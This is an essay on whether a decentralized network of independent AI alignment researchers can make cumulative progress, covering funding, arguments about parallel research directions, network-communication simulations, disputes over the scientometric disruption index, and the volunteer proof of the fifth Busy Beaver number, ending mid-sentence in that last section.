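# Can a decentralized network of independent researchers make progress on AI alignment?

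## Who independent alignment researchers are and what would count as progress

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities or research institutes. Independent researchers have no such employer and live on grants or do the research in their spare time. They choose their own questions and publish mostly on internet forums and preprint servers, which host papers without requiring journal review.

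It is hard to judge whether independent alignment researchers are collectively making progress, because many of them work on questions where nobody can quickly show who is right. In most research, an employer or supervisor sets the direction and journal referees look for mistakes. Independent alignment researchers largely lack both. That might not matter much where a failed experiment quickly exposes a wrong idea, but where mistakes are harder to show, a scattered group could write for years and agree with one another without getting closer to an answer.

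### Experimental and conceptual problems

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes inoculation prompting, a typical piece of experimental work. Developers worry that a model that picks up one mild bad habit in training will become more likely to misbehave in general. So they tell the model to misbehave in that mild way during training, and drop the instruction once the model is in use. Anyone can test whether this helps by training one copy of a model with the instruction and one without, then counting the bad answers from each.

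What it means for a system to have a goal is a conceptual problem, meaning that the right question, definition or framework is itself unsettled. A chess program plainly tries to win. A thermostat arguably tries to hold a temperature, and a language model can take on the aims of whatever character it is playing. To guarantee that an AI system's goals match its users' goals, researchers need a definition that distinguishes these cases. Measurement can't provide one, because researchers have to settle the definition before they know what to measure. Mathematics helps only partly, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions without showing that the definitions capture anything about real AI systems.

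Conceptual work persists partly because the systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, warned in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable and autonomous ones. Researchers therefore need arguments to connect experiments on current models to claims about future ones, and they disagree about those arguments.

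### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher chooses their own research questions and does not work on them as an employee of an AI company, university or research institute. A decentralized network is a group of these researchers who read, correct and build on one another's work without a common employer or director.

Independent researchers may be self-employed, set their own research direction, or both. John Wentworth, who has worked independently since 2019, drew this distinction in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He wrote that independence literally means self-employment, but in practice usually also means having no template or agenda to follow. A fellow at MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, may live on a stipend and have no employer, yet take the research question from the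 mentor. Conversely, two or three people who form a nonprofit so that donors can pay them are, on paper, employees of a research institute, though nobody above them picks their topics. Some company staff also pursue alignment ideas in the evenings while earning a salary unrelated to those ideas. Asking who chose the research question classifies these cases better than asking who pays the researcher, but many remain mixed.

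### How independents lived and published in 2021

Wentworth gives the fullest account of life as an independent researcher in its easier years. When he wrote it, he was 29, set his own agenda, and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things for a year, and received his first grant in late 2019. Each grant application took about a day to write, and he typically got a decision in about a month. He posted most of his results directly to LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research.

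The applications were short because applicants did most of their persuading earlier. Wentworth relayed a rough model of how people got funded, which came from Oliver Habryka, then one of the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Applicants could show a real grasp of the problem and a serious strategy in the application itself, which was rare, or have someone the managers trusted vouch for them. Failing both, they could point to online posts and comments that showed the same grasp, and Wentworth expected most newcomers to get funded this way. Publishing on the forum was therefore also, in effect, a job interview. The forum was a less dependable source of criticism, since experienced researchers skipped most posts that didn't look promising, and newcomers who wanted feedback often had to ask for it.

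Wentworth thought alignment suited independents because the field had no paradigm, meaning no shared methods and questions, and so needed people with no loyalty to existing ones. He compared it to the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, when every author had to start the subject over and spent as much effort responding to rival schools as studying light. Wentworth meant this as encouragement, but it also describes a field in which work does not accumulate, and optics stayed that way for centuries. Working without a director doesn't guarantee variety either. Wentworth quoted Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who had noticed that people who set out in an untried direction mostly end up in the same obvious one.

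### Who pays in 2026

The LTFF, which Wentworth considered the best source of money for this kind of work, was generous by the standards of research funding. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *December 2021* that it accepted 54 percent of applications, not counting those its managers rejected at first glance. But when donations became uncertain in 2023, the managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had met their standard for funding, as Bergal reported in *April 2023*.

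In 2026 the fund's managers decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other funders had entered the field since 2017 and that the managers had other valuable things to do. He also wrote that legal friction made some of the grants he was keenest on, including grants to individuals, disproportionately time-consuming and risky for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund. He had gradually narrowed what he would consider. About $3.7 million remained to give away.

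EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, counts more than 820 grants over the fund's lifetime, totaling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each. It has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with about $1 million to start and grants typically below $150,000. Individuals can apply, but the new fund's managers argue that the field needs more organizations and already has plenty of programs for finding and training people, so someone who wants to think alone for a year is no longer the obvious applicant. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the successor as a new fund without a track record, and reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too.

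Far larger sums come from a few rich donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in its 2025 round, according to *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). That is about as much as the LTFF gave out in its whole existence. Twelve people made recommendations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supplied the money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million going to AI, though to organizations of every kind rather than to independents in particular. For 2026, the fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million, again from Tallinn, with recommendations due through the autumn.

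A newer route is the funding platform that Habryka described in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). It accepts applications from individuals and, if their work qualifies as charitable, will act as their fiscal sponsor, the charity that legally receives the grant. Tentative pledges for the first round, which has results due around October 23, came to roughly $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million of that on condition that others match it, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, so the two accounted for about three fifths of the total.

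Governments also fund alignment research, but on different terms. UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and made 60 grants in its first round, from a £27 million fund that included £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average grant was around £450,000, more than ten times the LTFF's. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires a lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organization, and grants are normally paid monthly in arrears. Independent researchers may apply, but UK AISI would usually pair them with a sponsoring organization to receive and manage the grant. In February 2026, the institute promised a second round for the summer. It has since closed applications and says on the program's page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

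With so few funders, independent researchers' thinking is decentralized, but their income is much less so. Although no funder tells a grantee what to work on from week to week, and someone who does research in the evenings needs no funder, a small circle decides who can do it full time. Habryka had confirmed seven evaluators for the first Lightcone round. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, and two more, Parikh and Habryka himself, managed the LTFF. Habryka's organization also runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as Manifund's *Oliver Habryka* page shows, so the same organization runs the main venue and one of the main routes to funding. The funders also overlap. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that the LTFF took $675,000 from Tallinn in 2021. One reader of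 Parikh's announcement pointed out that in a field this small, many grants will go to friends and former colleagues of the people who award them.

Lightcone's procedure softens this. Each funder chooses how much to rank projects directly and how much to defer to evaluators, and nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. An unusual project therefore needs to convince only one funder in the circle, whereas a committee might require a majority.

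### How many people work on alignment

Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging current models toward better behavior by optimizing their output. Most of this work happens in the AI company teams that refine models after initial training. At five large companies, safety teams' share of staff ranged from under 1 percent to under 5 percent. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and conceded that they mostly capture work on problems one can already write a paper about. Such a count would miss early conceptual work by unaffiliated researchers.

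*PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, a 2026 forum post, has the nearest thing to a census of people working on the conceptual core of alignment. Its two authors work on AI safety but, by their own description, not on alignment. They list the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit pursuing a theoretical bet by its founder, Paul Christiano; probably Sequent, a group that had just announced itself; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered people at universities or on their own. They give no total, but the entries suggest dozens of people rather than hundreds. They class everything else, from testing for dangerous capabilities to policy, as indirect.

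The replies were sharp. One commenter counted "a few hundred people" in direct alignment work, including people studying how to supervise capable models, how training generalizes and what goes on inside neural networks. This commenter thought ARC's work was among the most promising on the conceptual difficulties, but called it a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress does not help. Others called the list inconsistent. They asked why it included DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, when debate is a way of producing training rewards and does not obviously work at every level of capability. The authors conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative and that they were not confident about where to draw the line.

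The dispute over who counts as an alignment researcher rests on a disagreement about the goal. If the goal is to find methods that work for an AI system of any capability, then most current research is at best preparation. One commenter suggested that it might be enough to align the earliest superintelligent systems and let them work out how to align their successors, which would be easier. On that view, experience with today's models seems much more central to the task. Skeptics reply that techniques that work now may work because the models are weak. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle this, so the dispute is itself a conceptual problem of the kind the field has trouble resolving.

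The choice of count also changes how much independents matter. They are a visible share of the tiny group in the narrow count, but a small minority in the broad one, which includes hundreds of company staff with ready access to the models. If Soares is right that researchers' efforts do not simply add up, neither count would measure how fast the work is going.

### Four tests

Progress is cumulative when later work uses, corrects or extends earlier work, so that the next researcher starts further along. Counting posts, grants or people cannot show whether this is happening. The answers to four questions about a particular piece of work give better evidence.

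1. Did others build on the result? Citations are weak evidence, since authors often cite out of courtesy. A later proof, experiment or tool that depends on the earlier work is much better. A refutation counts too, if it spares the next person the same mistake.

2. Did anyone find errors, and if so, who and how fast? A clean record proves little on its own, because it may only mean that nobody checked. An error that a stranger catches within days says more for a network than one that the author stumbles on years later.

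3. Did people outside the group come to rely on the work? Members of a small circle share assumptions, and often funders. A mathematician who needs a lemma, or a company deciding how to train a model, has less reason to be kind. Conceptual work can wait a long time for such users, so their absence weighs more against an old result than against a new one.

4. Who supplied the question, the money, the mentors and the venue? A result can be correct, useful and widely adopted and still owe little to decentralization, if a company posed the problem and an institute trained the people who solved it. In that case much of the credit belongs to the institutions that independents are supposed to be able to do without.

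## Whether adding separate researchers speeds up the work

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in roughly a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers with enough vision and drive to change the field's prospects start their own research directions and don't speed up existing ones. He named five such people. Soares saw no sign that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano had helped each other's programs. He said that John Wentworth had not sped up either program, that Adam Shimi had not sped up the work of any of those three, and that the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who studies a mathematical theory of learning agents, did not overlap with that of the other four.

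Soares thought a research leader could occasionally find one or two people who see the problem the same way, and with their help and some support staff might work about twice as fast. He thought the gain stopped there because the space of possible approaches is so large. In his view, few people have an intuition that could guide them toward a solution, most cannot make progress without one, and any two such intuitions will probably lead in different directions. He had tried several ways to get potential research leaders to pursue the same direction and failed each time, though he said others might succeed.

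He didn't think the field was doing anything wrong. He wrote that fields often begin with individuals exploring alone, and that later generations follow whoever found something good enough, as they followed Newton and Einstein. But he worried about serial time, the part of the work that must happen in sequence and that extra people cannot shorten. If alignment needs decades of it, recruiting more people will not produce a solution much sooner.

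Researchers can build on earlier work even when adding more of them at the same time doesn't speed it up. Einstein needed Newton's physics, even though Newton could not have halved the time Einstein took by working beside him. Soares himself suggested that only people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts might be able to see which approaches are workable. His argument is therefore about how fast researchers can progress by working at the same time, and it doesn't settle whether later researchers would have a head start.

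His evidence was one experienced insider's impression of a handful of careers, and his conclusion depended partly on his definitions. He counted people who set their own direction as visionaries and people who joined someone else's as helpers, which makes it nearly impossible for two visionaries to stack. LessWrong's moderators, who promoted the post, asked for historians to check the idea against a list of important discoveries. That would be a better test than the alignment field, because it would include problems that people eventually solved.

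### What other researchers replied

Many readers accepted the description but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that most directions will probably fail and nobody can tell which until someone has tried them, so each new direction raises the chance that at least one works. One reader thought the field should spread out even if researchers could combine their efforts on a few directions.

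Others pointed out that failed directions help the people who come later. Someone who knows only that advanced AI might be dangerous has many obvious ideas to examine, such as reading a network's internal workings, stopping it from pursuing goals at all, or finding an easy trick that avoids the problem. Each idea takes time to check. A latecomer can read what others found and start with a better understanding of the options, even while disagreeing with their priorities. This requires the earlier researchers to write up their failures and the latecomers to believe them. The newcomers whom Shimi saw converge on one obvious direction were apparently not using earlier findings.

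One commenter partly blamed forum culture, arguing that the alignment community could have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner if it had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who models living things as systems that predict their own sensations. The commenter said people instead invented their own formalisms because doing so was more fun and earned more karma, the forum's vote-based score, whereas academic referees would have forced them to build on existing work or go unpublished. The claim about Friston is hard to check because it is counterfactual. The broader complaint conflicts with Soares's explanation that researchers can follow only their own intuitions. If incentives cause the scatter, better incentives would reduce it, but if Soares is right, stricter referees would mostly stop researchers from publishing.

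Another reader thought that money limited the number of research directions. Most people this reader talked to had their own research intuitions but believed they had to fit someone else's picture of alignment research to get paid, and the reader thought they were usually right about that. With so few funders, the field could easily have fewer real directions than people capable of starting one.

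In response to Soares's failed attempts to make people stack, one commenter wrote that no large, complicated project speeds up in proportion to its staff. A thousand people can build a nuclear power station, but a million could not build it a thousand times faster. The commenter also argued that coordinating people is a skill and that researchers who try it a few times should expect to fail, so Soares's failures are weak evidence about alignment in particular. When someone else cited the great successes of concentrated effort, a reply listed concentrated efforts that had failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

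One reader asked what an elementary textbook written by all the leading alignment researchers would contain. This is a practical way to ask whether adding separate researchers speeds up the work, because the book would contain the results they all accept. If they could agree on only a few pages, newcomers would have little to build on, however much each researcher had learned alone.

### Waiting times and chances of success

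Soares offered a deliberately crude model in which every direction succeeds after exactly 30 years of study. How much extra directions help depends heavily on whether that time is fixed or can vary. The table compares his assumption with two others under which a single direction also takes 30 years on average. All directions start together, and the figures are the expected number of years until the first one succeeds.

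| Number of directions | Each takes exactly 30 years | Random times with a mean of 30 years | 10 fixed years, then a random wait with a mean of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

Under Soares's assumption, more directions never help, because they all finish on the same day. Nobody gets lucky and nobody finds a shortcut.

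The third column assumes that the times are independent and exponential. The chance that one direction is still unfinished after t years is then e^(−t/30), and the chance that all n are unfinished is e^(−nt/30). The first success therefore takes 30/n years on average, so ten separate researchers do as well as ten whose efforts add up perfectly. But the exponential assumption also implies that a direction that began yesterday is as likely to succeed next month as one that began twenty years ago. As a result, 300 directions would need only about five weeks on average to produce a success, which is too short for people even to learn the subject.

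The last column is more realistic. Each direction needs ten years of unavoidable serial work, followed by an exponential wait with a mean of 20 years, so ten directions take an average of 10 + 20/10 = 12 years. Adding the first nine directions saves 18 years, and adding the next ninety saves less than two. Both sides are partly right, because adding directions helps a great deal at first but cannot bring the total below the ten years of serial work.

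Newcomers also start late. Suppose one direction has already finished its ten years of serial work and nine others begin today. Only the old direction can succeed in the next decade, and it has about a 39 percent chance of doing so. The expected wait for a first success is about 9 years, compared with 20 for the old direction alone. Having ninety-nine newcomers instead of nine would shorten the wait only to about 8 years.

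These models assume, optimistically, that every direction eventually works. If each direction instead has a 5 percent chance of ever working, the chance that at least one of n directions works is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 40 percent for ten directions and about 92 percent for fifty. This is the best argument for a scattered field, but it depends on two assumptions that such a field may not satisfy.

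One assumption is that research directions fail independently. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that they all share a fatal assumption, and that each has an independent 10 percent chance of working if they don't. Each direction then has a 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 33 percent with ten directions and just under 50 percent with fifty, and adding more can't raise it above 50 percent. Researchers who learned the subject from the same forum posts and apply to the same funders plausibly do share assumptions, so counting them overstates the number of independent attempts.

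The calculation also assumes that people can recognize success. Suppose that one failed direction in ten looks convincing. Among fifty directions, two or three would work on average, and nearly five others would only appear to. An experiment or a checked proof can often tell the real solutions from the false ones, but on a conceptual problem, extra directions may add candidates faster than anyone can evaluate them.

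### How closely researchers should follow one another

Whether researchers fail independently depends partly on how much they hear from one another. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied this in simulations published in 2007 and 2010. The simulated researchers are like doctors choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion about the new treatment. In every round, each doctor gives patients whichever treatment they think is better, then sees their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to. They update their opinions using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

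Only doctors who use the new treatment learn anything about it. Suppose it is better than the old one but has an unlucky run early on. If every doctor sees every result, they may all switch to the old treatment at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that could reveal the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each sees results from only two neighbors, the bad results spread slowly and some doctors keep using the new treatment. Zollman found that the ring reached the right answer more often than the fully connected group, but took longer.

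Zollman's 2010 paper illustrated the danger with stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 seemed to show that bacteria did not live in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman also found that stubbornness could have the same benefit as poor communication, since people with strong initial opinions keep testing their preferred theory for longer. Combining the two made things worse, because stubborn people who communicated little stayed divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

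Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model in 2017 with a wider range of settings. Sparse connections helped only when learning was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and options of nearly equal quality. In Zollman's original runs, the two options' success rates had differed by only a tenth of a percentage point. On easier problems, the fully connected group was about as reliable as the sparsely connected one and still faster.

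Conceptual alignment has the small community and weak evidence that those narrow conditions require, but it differs from Zollman's model in two ways. His doctors choose between options fixed in advance, and they all agree about whether a patient recovered. People working on what it means for a system to have a goal invent the options as they go and often disagree about what would count as a success. The model applies more naturally to experimental work, where a decisive result may be easy to obtain, and there the findings of Rosenstock and her colleagues support more communication.

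A forum may also be less decentralized than its members' employment suggests, because people who work alone but read the same front page resemble the fully connected group in Zollman's model. For example, three isolated university departments might be less likely to share an early mistake than a hundred freelancers on LessWrong. There is some evidence for this concern in biomedical research, where claims from tightly centralized communities have been harder to replicate.

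### Measuring disruption

Simulations can show that scattered groups might do better or worse, but not how much scattering matters in practice. Two large studies in *Nature* tried to measure this for teams. One compared distant collaborators with people in the same city, and the other compared small teams with large ones. Both used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised to detect whether new work displaces the older work it builds on.

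The index looks at who cites a paper afterward. If later authors cite the paper but ignore its references, it has apparently replaced them, and the index calls it disruptive. If they cite it together with its references, it has apparently developed existing ideas. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. Suppose seven later papers cite only the new paper, three cite it along with its references, and thirty cite only the references. The score is then (7 − 3)/40, or 0.1. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

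### Remote teams

*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analyzed about 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. As the average distance between co-authors rose from zero to more than 600 kilometers, the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 28 to 22 percent, and the share for patents fell from 67 to 55 percent.

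Most of that gap disappeared when Lin and colleagues accounted for field, period, team size, career age and other differences, and compared the same authors with themselves. The share then fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 percent for patents. "Breakthrough" is also too strong a word for this measure, because a paper counts if its score is even slightly above zero, and about one in five papers does. The study is good evidence that distant teams produce a little less work of this kind, but it gives little reason to think that distance prevents great discoveries.

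The findings on who does what matter more for conceptual research. Lin and colleagues collected author contribution statements from 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the same scientists moved from onsite to remote teams, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63 to 51 percent, and the share who helped write the paper fell from 60 to 49 percent. The share who analyzed data also fell, from 58 to 50 percent, but the share who performed experiments hardly changed. Two co-authors were also less likely to conceive the research together when they worked remotely (28 percent, compared with 34 percent onsite).

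Distance particularly affected pairs of unequal standing. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together barely depended on how much more one was cited than the other. In remote teams, it fell from 33 percent for equally cited authors to 23 percent when one had ten thousand times as many citations. Newcomers in remote teams also got the technical tasks more often. This is the study's most worrying result for independent researchers, because a newcomer working alone in another city has the most to gain from thinking through a problem with an established researcher. Studies of scientists who lose an eminent collaborator also suggest that these relationships are hard to replace.

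These comparisons do not depend on the disruption index, so criticism of the index does not affect them. But the division of labor could cause the distance rather than result from it. Scientists may join a distant team because it has already chosen its question and needs someone with a particular technical skill.

*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) found that cross-border partnerships increased after 2020 while the citation impact of research declined. This is at best weak evidence that remote work lowers impact. The pandemic also closed laboratories and changed what people studied, so the decline may have little to do with meeting online.

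### Small teams and solo authors

One study of team size seems to favor independent researchers. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that the larger a team was, the less disruptive its work tended to be.

In the 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu and colleagues report that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percentile ranks for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5 percent of papers, but 72 percent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 percent. About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist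 and accounted for their content.

Small teams in the study also drew on older and less popular work. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint about forum culture, that people working alone neglect existing work. The small teams' papers took longer to be recognized.

Government grants seemed to remove this difference, since small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged support from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggested that cautious reviewers might choose safe projects, that applicants might propose what they expect reviewers to like, or that a funded plan might keep a small team from changing direction. Each explanation could apply to an independent researcher who lives from one grant to the next, although a short LTFF application committed its author to much less than a typical government proposal.

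James Evans gave funders advice close to the optimistic reply to Soares. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he advised them to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely disconnected efforts, since most would fail. That advice can make sense even if small teams aren't especially disruptive, because it only requires the attempts to be independent. The claim that small teams are especially disruptive depends on the index working, which researchers have since disputed.

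### The dispute over the index

Longer reference lists lower a paper's score for reasons unrelated to its ideas. In the worked example, also citing a popular methods paper that 960 other papers cite would raise R from 30 to 990 and lower the score from 0.1 to 0.004. A longer list also makes it more likely that a later paper happens to cite one of its entries, which moves that later paper from F to B.

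Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed how much this can matter. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. To isolate the effect of having more references, they compared ordinary articles in *PNAS* with longer, online-only articles it published between 2011 and 2015. The two groups had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the longer articles had 39 percent more references and disruption scores closer to zero. The difference in references accounted for the whole gap in scores.

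Petersen and colleagues then reanalyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, accounting for the number of references and citations. Disruption now rose slightly with team size, but the difference between 2 and 25 authors was only 0.09 standard deviations. They also criticized the remote-team study for not accounting for these numbers. That study used only the sign of the score, so a larger R could not affect its result, but a longer reference list could still turn a positive score negative. The study's adjusted gap for papers was less than one percentage point, so even a small bias of this kind might matter.

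Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the team-size study in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, arguing that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, too short for small teams' papers, which gather citations more slowly. They reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window, but found that it turned negative again with windows of ten years or more. The reversal also appeared when they followed the same 676,831 papers from 2005 over both periods, so it did not come from comparing papers published in different years.

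Both sides could reproduce their results, so the choice of method evidently mattered a great deal. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran 320 combinations of the disputed choices on papers from 2000 to 2005. About 69 percent showed a statistically significant disadvantage for larger teams. They then discarded combinations they thought hard to defend, such as those that used five-year windows or didn't compare authors with themselves. Of the 60 that remained, 58 showed a significant disadvantage and none showed a significant advantage.

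The effect was tiny, however. Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by an average of about 5 percent of a standard deviation, compared with a gap of about 30 percent between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally in practice. Their sample came almost entirely from the natural sciences and medicine, but their study is the fairest test of the original dispute because it addresses both sides' objections.

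The newest analysis, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, reverses the finding. Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then increased with team size, even with a 30-year citation window. They also proposed a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

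Huang and Xie tested the new measure by checking whether it ranked Nobel Prize papers and other celebrated work above ordinary papers. It did so in at least 94 percent of random pairings on each of six lists. The old index did so in between 26 and 79 percent, and was worse than chance on two lists. This is serious evidence against the old index, but the new measure may be partly measuring fame. A paper with 10 later citations, 3 of them shared with a reference that 500 other papers cite, would score (7 − 3)/510, or about 0.008, against that reference. With 1,000 citations in the same proportions, it would score (700 − 300)/1,500, or about 0.27. Celebrated papers have many citations, and larger teams' papers also tend to have more. Huang and Xie showed that the number of references alone could not reproduce their rankings, but the number of citations is a more likely source of bias.

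Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Funk, defend the old index in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* They collected 105 studies and found that most reported declining disruption over time. Some of the studies used the text of patents or similarities between products instead of citations. They also objected that Petersen's sample began after the steepest decline and excluded papers with fewer than ten references, some of which may be the most original. But nearly all this evidence concerns change over decades, and an index could track a historical decline correctly and still misrank a solo author against a team of ten.

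After these reanalyses, the 2019 result gives independent researchers little reason to expect an advantage from working in small teams. *SciSciNet* (2023), which describes an open database of scientific publications, reproduced the original pattern on 48.6 million papers, so there is no need to doubt the arithmetic. But there is doubt about what the index measures, and the small-team advantage has shrunk as researchers have handled the index more carefully.

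### Solo researchers on a forum

Neither *Nature* study covered anyone quite like an independent alignment researcher. Lin, Frey and Wu excluded single-author papers, so their results compare one kind of team with another and cannot show whether someone who works alone would do better by joining a remote team. Joining one is often the realistic alternative to working alone for a person who lives far from other alignment researchers.

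The team-size study did include solo authors, but someone who publishes a journal article alone often has a university job, colleagues nearby and referees to satisfy. Someone who publishes a forum post alone may have a different kind of help. Ten commenters might find a gap in the argument, suggest a repair and point out related work, which is much of what co-authors do, but the post would still count as solo work.

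The data are weakest for computing, the academic field closest to alignment research. Wu and colleagues found that the small-team pattern did not hold consistently in computing and engineering, and they noted that their database omitted the conference papers in which those fields publish much of their work. Alignment research appears in journals even less often.

The studies also measure citations between papers. A score can show that later papers stopped citing older work, but not whether a community came closer to solving a problem or how many years it saved. Soares's argument is about the years saved. To test it with citation data, someone would have to follow a set of problems from first attempt to solution and count how many separate directions people tried along the way.

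If the index were applied to a forum, it could even reward the habit that critics blame for slowing the field down. Suppose someone reinvents an idea from control theory, renames it and cites one or two blog posts. If other forum members cite the new post without reading the control theory, the post will score as highly disruptive. An author who found, credited and extended the original work would score lower, even though that would give the next researcher a better starting point.

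## The Busy Beaver Challenge: a hard problem solved by volunteers online

People tried to find the fifth Busy Beaver number for about sixty years. For most of that time they worked separately and often could not check one another's results. In 2022 a group of volunteers began working on it together online, and two years later proved the answer. The problem comes from theoretical computer science, not alignment, but its solution shows how well a decentralized network can work under favorable conditions.

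### Five-state Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and it reads one cell at a time. It is in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, so a five-state machine has a table with ten entries. For example, a machine that reads a 0 in state A might write a 1, move right and enter state B. An entry can also be empty, and the machine halts if it reaches one.

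Every machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s. Some halt and others run forever. S(5) is the most steps that any five-state machine takes before halting. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962, and by 1983 researchers had proved the first four values, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870.

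Each of the ten entries can be empty or hold one of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion. Most are redundant, because renaming the states or changing a rule that a machine never reaches doesn't affect whether it halts. Blanchard and colleagues started with an empty table and filled in an entry only when the machine reached it. This left 181,385,789 machines, and they had to show that each one either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts.

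One can show that a machine halts by running it, and a laptop gets through 47 million steps quickly. But running a machine can't show that it will never halt, because it might halt on the next step. One five-state machine falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one by one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Anyone who could compute S(n) for every n would have such a method, since an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will run forever.

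Researchers therefore need different arguments for different kinds of machine. For example, a machine might sweep back and forth across a block of 1s, making the block one cell longer on every pass. It never repeats itself exactly, but researchers can prove that it never halts by showing that each pass must lead to another like it.

Other machines do something closer to number theory. Aaronson (2024) explained in *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* that the winning machine in effect starts with 0 and repeatedly applies a formula that depends on the remainder after dividing by 3. It goes from 0 to 6, 16, 34 and so on up to 12,284, then halts because that is the first number in the sequence with a remainder of 2. Larger machines can encode famous problems. Someone has built a 25-state machine that halts only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so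 proving S(25) would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. Nobody knew in advance whether a five-state machine might encode a problem just as hard. Allen Brady, who proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5).

### Why earlier work was hard to build on

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989 but didn't show that it was the winner. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, a hobbyist known as Skelet, published a program that he said settled every five-state machine except 43. It was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, so others could not easily check his claim. A few years later Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 machines left after settling 900 by hand, but Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his code nor the 900 proofs. Even Brady's proof of S(4) depended partly on long printouts he had examined "to the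 author's satisfaction".

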